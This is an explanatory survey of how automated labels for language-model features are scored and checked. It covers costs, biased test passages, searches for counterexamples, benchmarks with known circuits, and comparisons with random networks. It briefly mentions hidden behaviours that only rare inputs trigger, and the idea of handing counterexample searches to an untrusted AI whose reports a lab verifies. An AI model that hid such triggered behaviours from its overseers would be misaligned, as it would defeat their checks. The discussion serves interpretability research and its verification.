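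A full description of a feature may need to cover both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Both facts are needed to infer that the feature relates to trade wars and bidding wars.

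Two methods that take little compute label a feature by its effect on the network's output. The first uses the network's output matrix to find the words that the feature's direction most promotes or suppresses. The second amplifies the feature on a few passages and records which words become more or less likely. In both cases, a language model turns the list of words into a label.

They also tested each label against the feature's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the first five produce a higher average activation. For the output test, the network writes texts with the feature amplified and with each of two random features amplified, and a judge model picks the set that fits the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives pass rates for one group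 of features in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

| How the label was written | Input test | Output test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From activating passages | 56% | 50% |
| From the words the feature promotes or suppresses | 20% | 48% |
| From the effect of amplifying it | 25% | 53% |
| From all three | 63% | 52% |

The differences in the last column are within the margin of error, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues report wider gaps for other features. They call the output test fairly noisy. The input test is lenient, because the label "animals" could pass for a feature that fires only on birds if one of the five sentences mentioned a bird.

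### What a label costs and what its score costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of writing and scoring labels with Llama 70B, an openly available model. The embedding score in the last row comes from a much smaller model, which measures how similar the label is to each passage.

| Step | Passages per feature | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
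| Writing the label | 40 | At least 1,280 | $20 |
| Detection | 100 | 17,000 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 100 | 19,600 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 100 | 104,900 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | 100 | 496,900 | $18,700 |
| Embedding | 100 | 4,000 | $50 |

Computing any score in the table costs more than writing the label. Detection costs about 29 times as much, and token-by-token simulation more than 900 times as much. Token-by-token is the only form of simulation possible with many commercial models, because the faster form needs token probabilities that their providers don't release.

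The dollar figures probably exaggerate the difference, since they seem to be based on different prices per token. At the price used for scoring, about 34 cents per million tokens, the 40 example passages used to write each label would alone cost about $44 per 100,000 labels. Detection uses at most about 13 times as many input tokens as writing the label.

An earlier EleutherAI comparison used July 2024 prices for GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model. Writing a million labels cost $160, and scoring them by detection or fuzzing cost $125 with five passages per feature. At that rate, scoring is cheaper than writing only up to about six passages per feature. EleutherAI's own tests used 70, which would cost $1,750, or about 11 times as much as writing the labels.

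The generator-verifier gap concerns the cost of producing a correct label, which may take several attempts. If one label in five is right, producing a million correct labels takes five million attempts and costs $800 at EleutherAI's prices. That is less than half the cost of scoring a million labels once. Scoring would be cheaper only if fewer than about one label in 11 were right.

Labels based on a feature's effect on the network's output take even less computation to produce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that collecting activating passages for one class of features in a small Gemma model takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, and that the amplification method takes about 400 times fewer. However, their output test requires the network to write 36 short texts for every label and a judge model to read them.

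If a person needed two minutes to judge a label, judging all 307,200 from Bills and colleagues would take more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. The two minutes are a guess, because these cost comparisons cover tokens and dollars but not hours. Automatic detection would cost about $1,800 at the rate in the table. Writing the labels by hand would also take years, so automation saves people time on both steps. That saving doesn't show that judging a label is quicker than writing one.

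Human raters commonly see only the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether the label fits them, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). Estimating how well the label fits across all inputs takes many more ratings. In work on vision models, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) cut the cost of such estimates about 30-fold by choosing the most informative inputs. Using a statistical method to combine several people's ratings reduced the number of ratings needed about fivefold further.

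### How the test passages change the verdict

Suppose a label's predictions flag 90% of the passages where the feature fires and 5% of the passages where it doesn't. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two groups, here (90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5%. On a test with 100 passages of each kind, the predictions flag 95 passages, 90 of them correctly.

Now suppose the feature fires on 1 passage in 1,000. Among a million ordinary passages, it fires on 1,000, and the predictions correctly flag 900 of them. They also wrongly flag 49,950 of the other 999,000. The feature therefore fires on only 900 of the 50,850 flagged passages, or about 1.8%.

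How much this matters depends on how the label is used. When the feature fires, the label still describes the passage correctly nine times out of ten, but using the label to predict where the feature will fire gives about 55 false alarms for every correct prediction.

The false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half the flagged passages to be right. A test with 100 inactive passages is too small to establish a rate that low. Establishing it with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 inactive passages without a single error. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, that would raise the cost of detection from $588 to about $19,000 per 100,000 labels.

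The choice of text can also change which labels score highest. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that average scores are stable across most conditions, but the set of top-scoring features can change almost completely with the corpus or the random draw of passages. Some of the change between corpora may occur because a feature is specific to one kind of text. But changes between random draws make it harder to trust a particular label, even if the average is reliable enough for comparing two autoencoders.

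A feature with a high automatic score may still fail to respond to newly written text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features that scored above 0.9 but did not respond to text generated to activate them. The way the generated passages began may explain three of these failures. Other features responded reliably to new text and looked interpretable, but scored 0.6 or less.

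Even the claim that a feature never fires depends on the text used to test it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested features that Neuronpedia, a public database of features and labels, listed as dead because nothing in its data activated them. They built new prompts from output-side labels and word lists, and activated 62% of the dead features from one part of the network and 9% of those from another.

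The way a test is built can also reveal its answers. Chen examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. Most of the passages where a feature fired had been cut so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that read the label reached 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software, and the rule's lead became statistically unclear if the marks on inactive passages were placed at random. However, a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their positions, reached 0.969.

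Chen didn't find that the scoring models were exploiting these clues. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models were usually right, and Chen found no clear evidence that the clue changes how features rank. Still, it is hard to treat a score of 0.838 as evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label scores higher.

One remedy is to repeat the test with the labels shuffled among the features. On passages cut at random positions, an open model with 8 billion parameters averaged a simulation score of 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The real labels therefore carried information, though a correlation of 0.194 is low.

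### Agreement with human judgement

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 labels on a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for embedding, the cheapest score.

Newer studies report closer agreement, but on narrower questions. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to predict from a label which passages activate a feature. The model's predictions matched those of human annotators 97.3% of the time, yet the reported correlation was only 0.74. Each feature had 15 test passages, so one disagreement changes a feature's score by almost seven percentage points. The agreement is good evidence that the model applies a label much as a person would, but little evidence that the label is right, because a person and a model given the same misleading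 label will make the same wrong predictions.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated how plausible the descriptions of 40 features were, without seeing the automatic scores. One annotator's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the automatic ones on 38 features, and the other's matched on 37. The sample deliberately included low, middle and high scores, which tends to make agreement easier than among features of similar quality. Because the annotators judged plausibility, they may also have passed descriptions that were plausible but false.

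Human judgement may not be a better standard than a model's for checking labels against a feature's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave three graduate students the output test for 100 features, and a statistical test supported using the judge model in their place. The model did better than the students, perhaps because the task requires noticing subtle changes across many short texts. When graduate students rated labels directly, labels written from activating passages scored well for describing what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues caution that this may be partly because the students compared these labels with the same data used to write them.

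## Searching for counterexamples to a label

A label such as "text about Canada" implies that the feature fires on every passage that fits the label and on no others. Detection and fuzzing scores test this only on sampled passages. Samples seldom include the passages on which the label would fail, so anyone checking it seriously has to find or write them. To do that, they need some idea of what else the feature might respond to, and forming one is the same kind of work as writing a label.

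### Rival labels and near misses

Suppose the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly all come from contracts and court filings, and a model labels the feature "legal language". At least two other labels fit the same passages, "the phrase 'pursuant to'" and "references to numbered parts of a document". To choose among the labels, a checker writes sentences on which they disagree and runs the network on each.

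| Sentence | "Legal language" predicts | "The phrase 'pursuant to'" predicts | "Numbered parts" predicts | The feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tenant shall pay rent pursuant to clause 4. | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The judge ruled that the landlord had broken the law. | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Pursuant to Grandma's wishes, we ate the cake first. | Silent | Fires | Silent | Fires |
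| Whisk the eggs as in step 4. | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |

The first sentence resembles the top passages and doesn't help choose between the three labels, because the feature should fire under all of them. Each of the other sentences distinguishes one label from the other two, and "legal language" gives the wrong prediction for two of these sentences. The sentence about the cake shares a phrase with the legal passages but has nothing to do with law. A corpus is unlikely to contain anything like it, since people rarely use the phrase outside formal documents. The checker wrote it only because they suspected that the phrase was making the feature fire.

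The checker then revises the label. The feature may respond only to "pursuant to" or to any formal preposition, such as "notwithstanding", so the checker writes new sentences to test which. By this point, the checker has a better label than the one being tested.

Refuting a label takes less insight than writing a correct one, though. A checker who wrongly guessed that the feature responds to the numbered parts could still have written the sentence about the judge, which is enough to refute the label "legal language". Confirming the label "pursuant to" takes more insight, because the checker has to think of every plausible alternative and rule it out.

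Neuronpedia labeled one feature of Qwen3-4b, a small model from Alibaba, as English negative contractions with "n't". The feature responds to "can't", but when Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried "won't" and "don't" in *SAGE*, it did not activate. A feature of Gemma 2 had a label about synchronization in computer code, where programs use "locks". As expected from its label, this feature did not activate on a sentence about turning the lock on a door. That result ruled out the alternative explanation that the feature responds to the word "lock".

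Sometimes the counterexamples are already in the data. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) examines a feature that fires on words about searching and has perfect detection and fuzzing scores. Yet the feature does not fire on other uses of the same words in the passages that activate it. The paper attributes the perfect scores partly to the scoring method, which used random inactive passages instead of ones close in meaning to the active passages.

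In other cases, the rival label comes from looking at a neighbouring feature. *DECODE* (2026), which includes a study of how experts judge labels, describes a feature that fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford". The label "words beginning with 'sta'" fits all three, but the feature apparently skips "state", and a second feature fires only on that word. The expert noticed the gap by reading the two features side by side.

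### Early audits

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a neuron's label can depend more on the corpus than on the neuron. They ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on 624,712 sentences from four corpora and looked at the ten sentences in each corpus that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a case.

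Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set was random. Both found one in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. They also both found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, so a clear pattern was no evidence that a neuron had a special role. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

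Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the layout of that space, where similar sentences lie close together and each corpus occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, and which sentences those are depends on the corpus. They advise testing every label on several corpora. This is a crude way to find rival labels, since each corpus yields its own label and counterexamples to the others.

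Huang, Geiger and colleagues looked for failures more directly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They drew 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and they put each into a sentence to see whether the neuron fired. To see whether the neuron also fired on text that didn't fit the label, they searched a large corpus for text that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge the fit. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

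On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test cases that fit its label, and 50% of the cases on which it fired fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Any activation above zero counted as firing. A higher threshold would probably have raised the 50% and lowered the 64%.

Huang and colleagues also explain how such labels could score so well. The simulation score used five passages with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can expose the mistake only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share *p* of all passages do, the probability is

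`1 − (1 − p)^5 ≈ 5p`

If there is one such passage in a thousand, this is about 0.5%. In a test built from the label, about half the sentences would contain "2001".

The team also tested whether the network uses these neurons as their labels suggest. In one task, the prompt was "The capital of Canada is", and the team replaced the activations of neurons with location labels with the ones they had for another country. If those neurons carried the location, the answer should have changed to the other country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. The team found no task on which a single neuron could change the answer.

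### Searches by language models

Language models can now run the whole search. In SAGE, OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the ten passages that most strongly activate a feature, proposes four labels and writes a test text for each. After seeing the resulting activations, it accepts, rejects or revises the label, or runs another test. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop that by default uses 24 test cases per feature, including edge cases and adversarial ones. Its default target is 80% accuracy, so a label can fail four of the 24 tests and still meet it.

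Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three models. On average, 59% of the sentences written from SAGE's labels drove the feature to at least half its known maximum, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia's. The improvement was much less visible in simulation on sampled passages, where the average correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. Even after SAGE's search, about four in ten of the new sentences didn't reach half the maximum. The sentence-writing test also favours narrow labels, because a label that names one exact word makes it easy to write sentences that activate the feature.

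One round of SAGE used about 26,500 tokens, roughly 27 times the number EleutherAI measured in 2024 for writing a single label, and a feature can take several rounds. Han and colleagues present this loop as a way to produce labels, but using it to check a label would take much the same steps and a similar number of tokens.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop only to search for counterexamples to labels. It examines features that other researchers' methods would select as "reasoning features" because they are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. The obvious alternative explanation is that these features respond to words common in worked solutions, such as "wait" or "therefore".

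The first test took little compute and didn't require a language model to write text. Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, including those with only small effects. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, the effect was large for 614 of 1,400 features, or 44%.

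Features that didn't respond to the inserted words went to a second test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature might be detecting and wrote text with that pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the feature most. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached half the feature's maximum activation, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

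None of the 248 features tested this way kept the label "reasoning", and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". The search took about two hours on one GPU for each group of at most 20 features, not counting Gemini's computation. At six minutes per feature, 100,000 features would take 10,000 GPU-hours.

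This 100% overturn rate doesn't carry over to ordinary labels. Ma and colleagues chose the features by a method they already doubted, and "reasoning" is a far more ambitious label than "text about Canada". They also acknowledge that their definition of a reasoning feature is strict. Without a feature known to track reasoning, it is hard to tell whether any feature could have passed.

The closest estimate of how often ordinary labels fail comes from *automating interpretability with agents*, a post that reviews the labels of 50 Gemma 2 features by hand. Nineteen labels failed its criteria: only 2 were factually wrong, 7 were not sensitive enough, 7 missed that the feature is better described by its effect on the output, and 3 were unclear or wordy. The reviewers judged the labels against set criteria, and a determined search for counterexamples might well have overturned more.

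### What a clean sample proves

A checker who doesn't want to think of rivals can test more random passages instead. Suppose the label is right on all *n* of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rates that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence are those for which this probability is at least 5%, so

`p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

For 300 passages, the limit is about 1%. That sounds low, but many features fire far less often. If a feature is active on 0.1% of passages, a failure rate of 1% allows ten errors for every activation. There is also a 74% chance that 300 random passages contain no activation at all. The label "this feature never fires" would then pass without a single failure. To limit the errors to a tenth of the activations, the checker would need about 30,000 passages without a failure. (Hidden behaviours that only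 rare inputs trigger raise the same difficulty.)

The checker can avoid much of this problem by taking two samples, one of 300 passages on which the feature fires and one of 300 passages that fit the label. If neither sample contains a counterexample, the label misses at most about 1% of the activations, and the feature fails to fire on at most about 1% of the passages that fit the label. These bounds hold even if the feature rarely fires, though the samples are then harder to collect.

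The first sample is easy to collect, because a computer can scan a corpus once and record where every feature fires. Collecting the second requires reading the corpus and checking each passage against the label. If the label fits one passage in a thousand, finding 300 that fit means reading about 300,000. At Paulo and colleagues' price for detection, that costs roughly $18 per label, compared with about half a cent for their standard test. A keyword search could lower the cost for some labels. A model could also write the passages, as GPT-3.5 did for Huang and colleagues, but then the 1% limit applies only to the kind of passage that model writes.

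Neither sample covers text unlike the corpus, such as the sentence about the cake. A targeted search can reach such text, but the 3/*n* calculation doesn't apply when it finds no counterexample, because the searcher chose the inputs. An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence for a label if the same search usually finds counterexamples to wrong labels. Suppose half the labels are wrong. If the search finds counterexamples to 80% of the wrong labels and none of the right ones, 83% of the remaining labels are right. If it finds counterexamples to only 40% of the wrong labels, 63% of the remaining labels are right.

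Better statistics can reduce the number of tests needed. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes tests that researchers can stop at any sample size without raising the rate of false positives. The method also limits the share of false discoveries across a set of features. However, it tests whether ablating a feature matters, not whether the feature's label is right.

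### Confirming and sharing counterexamples

The best argument that checking is easier is that a counterexample, once found, takes one run of the network to confirm. A lab could therefore give the search to an AI system it doesn't trust, or to several competing ones, and verify each reported counterexample itself.

Confirming a counterexample also requires agreement on what the label predicts. GPT-4 labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It isn't clear whether this label is refuted if the neuron doesn't fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels in that collection contain the phrase "related to", which makes them hard to refute. Whether an example counts against a label also depends on the threshold for firing. Huang and colleagues' audit treats any activation above zero as firing, so a weak activation on an unrelated word counts against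 the label. In Ma and colleagues' search, an unrelated text counts only if it reaches half the maximum activation. One odd sentence refutes the claim about all text, but the label may still be useful, so for most purposes the checker also needs to know how common such failures are.

One run of the network gives the activation of every feature, so a text written to test one label also yields data on thousands of others. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find the feature for a given concept, lets an agent submit up to 64 texts at a time and returns activations with their ranks among all the features. But a near miss written for the label "pursuant to" tests almost every other label no better than any other unrelated sentence would.

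A rival explanation that applies to many labels takes less work than one specific to a single label, because researchers need to think of it only once. One such explanation is that a feature responds to particular wording rather than to the content its label describes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests this by rewriting the same sentences in other words, languages and scripts, and counting how often features whose labels describe content fail to fire on the new versions.

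Other methods find near misses in existing text. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select inactive sentences that resemble active ones. They report that these sentences falsify labels more effectively and that labels tend to be too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds passages that do not activate the feature but do activate another with a similar direction. EleutherAI had tried the same idea in 2024. It did not try having a language model write the counterexamples, noting that models were not consistently good at producing text that almost contains a concept.

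A computer can try every possible input if the inputs are very short. The agent in *From Input to Output* can insert every token in the vocabulary into a template such as "The" followed by the token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that takes 50,000 short runs and doesn't require a guess about what the feature responds to. But this search would miss a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and trying every pair of tokens would take 2.5 billion runs.

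Automation and sharing save most of the human time and make the known kinds of rival easy to test, but a person or model still has to propose the unfamiliar ones. In SAGE, GPT-5 proposes the labels, writes the tests and judges the results, so a possibility it misses when writing a label may also be missing from its tests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has two models from different companies test each other's labels, which helps to the extent that they miss different possibilities.

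## Testing the checks where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true label of most features in a trained network, so researchers can't easily measure how often a check accepts wrong labels. They get around this by building a function, neuron or network whose mechanism they know. They can then test a check on both right and wrong explanations and count its false acceptances and false rejections.

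*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains an example small enough to work by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either node alone would produce it. Suppose four people make different claims about which nodes make up the mechanism. One check sets every node outside the claimed circuit to zero and compares the circuit's output with the network's. A stricter check also forces A or B to a chosen value and compares how the network and the circuit respond.

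| Claimed mechanism | With all other nodes set to zero | With A or B also forced to a value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither node | Wrong when X = 1 | Wrong |
| A alone | Always right | Wrong when X = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
| B alone | Always right | Wrong when X = 0 and A is forced to 1 |
| Both nodes | Always right | Always right |

The first check accepts two incomplete accounts. Preferring the smallest circuit would reject the complete account and leave the two incomplete ones tied. The stricter check accepts only the complete account. We know which interventions distinguish these accounts, but finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem.

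### Functions with known descriptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions for testing AI systems that write explanations. A system runs a function on inputs of its choice and then describes the function in words or code. Many of the functions have a deliberate irregularity. For example, one returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America.

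They scored code by running it and comparing its output with the real function's. They scored a description in words by giving it to a language model along with three input-output pairs, one from the real function and two from other functions. The model had to pick the pair that fit the description, ten times per function.

GPT-4 did best of the four models tested. Its code was right for 23% of the functions on strings of letters, while its descriptions of the same functions succeeded 82% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Schwettmann and colleagues note that the test of descriptions is more forgiving of vague or slightly wrong answers. Writing exact code is also harder than describing a function, so leniency may not explain the whole difference.

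A wrong description of the function with the South American exception can pass, because only two of the function's ten test cases come from the exception. A description that omits the exception still scores at least 80% if the scoring model makes no mistakes.

Another function responds to words about road transport. GPT-4 tried "bus", which scored 0.98, and "train", which scored 0.13, and concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. GPT-4's own result for "train" contradicts this description, because a train is a ground transportation vehicle. The test would expose this mistake only if "train" or something similar happened to be among the wrong options.

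The known answers are not perfect either. A language model simulates each function that responds to a concept. Its average response was 0.85 to words that people had associated with the concept and 0.08 to words associated with other concepts, so even a correct description will sometimes lead to a wrong prediction.

### Networks with a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program is then the correct explanation of the network. However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that most weights and activations in such a network are zero, unlike in trained networks. A check that works well on compiled networks may depend on those zeros.

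They therefore trained networks to carry out the programs in the intended way. The training has three parts:

1. The network must give the same output as the program.
2. If one step of the program takes the value it had on another input, and the matching component of the network does too, the two outputs must still agree.
3. Patching a component that has no role in the program must not change the network's output.

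The third requirement is new. Without it, a network that is supposed to compute 3x + 2 in one node could give the right answers while other nodes do part of the computation. The collection has 86 networks, and one contains a simplified version of the circuit that picks "Mary".

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods of finding circuits. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, which removes components one at a time, recovered the planted circuits significantly better than subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which found no clear difference between the two methods, relied partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Those circuits may be incomplete, so a method could score lower for finding something that people had missed.

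The new ranking may partly reflect how the networks were trained. Their gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the network, were very small, perhaps because training continued until the networks imitated the programs perfectly. This may have hurt the performance of subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients, unlike the winning algorithm. But another method that uses gradients did about as well as the winner, so such methods can still work well when gradients are small.

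A check may also disagree with a planted circuit because the known answer is wrong. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components inside the circuits affected the output. When they used zeros instead, some components outside the circuits did too. Either the circuits leave something out or, as many researchers believe, zero ablation is unreliable.

More recent work uses the same networks to grade written explanations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) traces components of the InterpBench networks back to the program steps they carry out, which gives a known answer for what each component does. It covers 84 circuits with 163 components. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes InterpBench and MIB, a similar benchmark, as examples of standards for testing circuit-finding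 methods.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested formulas for scoring how well a label predicts a neuron's activity. Their first example uses pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that activates only on the three pets. One formula, overlap, divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these.

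| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" gets a perfect first score, and "dog" and "cat" each get a perfect second score. Only overlap ranks "pet" above all three. Human raters who see only the inputs that activate a neuron most are estimating the first score, so they can't tell when a label is too broad.

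Oikarinen and colleagues then made correct labels too narrow, by removing a random half of the inputs each one covers, or too broad, by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. A formula passes if, in both tests, the score drops by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 for over 90% of real neurons and over 90% of simulated neurons that match their labels perfectly. The table shows how often some of the scores dropped on real neurons.

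| Score | Label made too narrow | Label made too broad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99% | 99.9% |
| Overlap | 94% | 99.8% |
| Correlation on a sample that is half strong activations | 88% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Share of activating inputs that fit | 99% | 0% |
| Share of fitting inputs that activate | 46% | 99.8% |

Five of the 18 formulas passed: correlation, overlap, cosine similarity and two other combinations of the first two scores in the pet example. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 of a million inputs and its label fits exactly those. A label twice as broad covers another 1,000 inputs, but these are only 0.1% of the inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire. Balanced accuracy therefore drops from 100% to 99.95%, while overlap drops from 1 to 0.5. Any ordinary test would be too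 noisy to detect the drop in balanced accuracy.

The third row of the table resembles the way OpenAI sampled passages for simulation scoring. Oikarinen and colleagues say this sampling explains why Huang and colleagues found that labels with very high simulation scores did poorly in their audit. Changing the formula takes no extra work, but correlation passed only on a representative sample of inputs, which has to be large for a neuron that rarely fires.

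Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the formulas on neurons whose concepts they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, which each stand for one category. They scored every neuron with every candidate label and measured how well each formula ranked the correct neuron-label pairs above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives about 0. Correlation averaged 0.88 and overlap 0.81, so even the best formula sometimes ranked a wrong label above a right one. Another formula, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, averaged 0.80 despite failing the test with narrow labels. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing both tests as a minimum requirement, and these results show that it doesn't guarantee a much better ranking.

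A good formula can also give a right label a low score. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) simulates a neuron whose concept appears in 0.2% of inputs. The neuron's activation averages 1 when the concept is present (standard deviation 0.2) and 0 when it is absent (standard deviation 0.5). A label that correctly identifies every input containing the concept would have a correlation of only about 0.09 with the activations, so a cut-off of 0.8 would reject it. Testing more inputs would not raise the correlation, because most of the variation in the activations is random activity on the 99.8% of inputs without the concept.

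### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned is wrong. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to autoencoders trained on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

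The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest ones. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced the vector that represents each word with new random numbers every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

Features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words. One fires on "Stark", whether in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" or "Tony Stark", but its label wrongly describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another fires on "papers", and its label correctly names the word.

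The second example suggests a defense of the scores. A random network still receives structured input, because each word enters as the same vector every time. The random layers transform that vector but can leave it distinguishable from others, so an autoencoder may recover it. The control in which a word's vector changes between occurrences destroys this structure, and the scores collapse, as they should. Heap and colleagues similarly show with small models that random layers can preserve such structure and may strengthen it, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

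So similar scores don't show that fuzzing accepts wrong labels. A label saying that a feature fires on "papers" can be correct in a random network without showing that the network learned anything about papers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned computation. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features also had labels that scored well, but the average score doesn't reflect this difference.

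*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them. For a neural network, the checker repeats the whole analysis on B random networks and calculates

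`p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)`

If 3 of 100 random networks score as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. A low value means random weights would seldom score that well.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple models trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But none of them did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions.

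A trained network can also outperform a randomized one in this test. In a small Pythia model, a probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of places. After the trained word vectors passed through randomized later layers, a probe still explained about 38%. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones, which is evidence that the model had learned some geography beyond what was in its word vectors. Randomizing the word vectors as well would have tested a different claim, so the checker has to choose which parts to randomize.

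With B random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 of them. The check then needs at least 19 times as much computation as the analysis it tests. This matters little for probes, which are quick to train, and the paper lists controls that need less computation, such as shuffling the labels. For sparse autoencoders, it would mean training at least 19 more for each layer. A lab could use the same 19 to test all the features in the layer together, but a test of the average score gives little information about any one label.

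### From built networks to trained ones

Suppose we test a check on one wrong explanation for each of the 86 InterpBench networks, and it rejects them all. By the 3/*n* rule, its false acceptance rate is at most about 3.5%. That limit applies only to networks and wrong explanations like the ones tested.

The InterpBench networks are very small and each does a single task, whereas a language model does many tasks with the same components. They have so few features that Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders. They resemble ordinary small networks more than compiled networks do, both in an example of how their weights are distributed and in how they respond when Conmy and colleagues' algorithm removes components. But this doesn't show that they resemble large networks.

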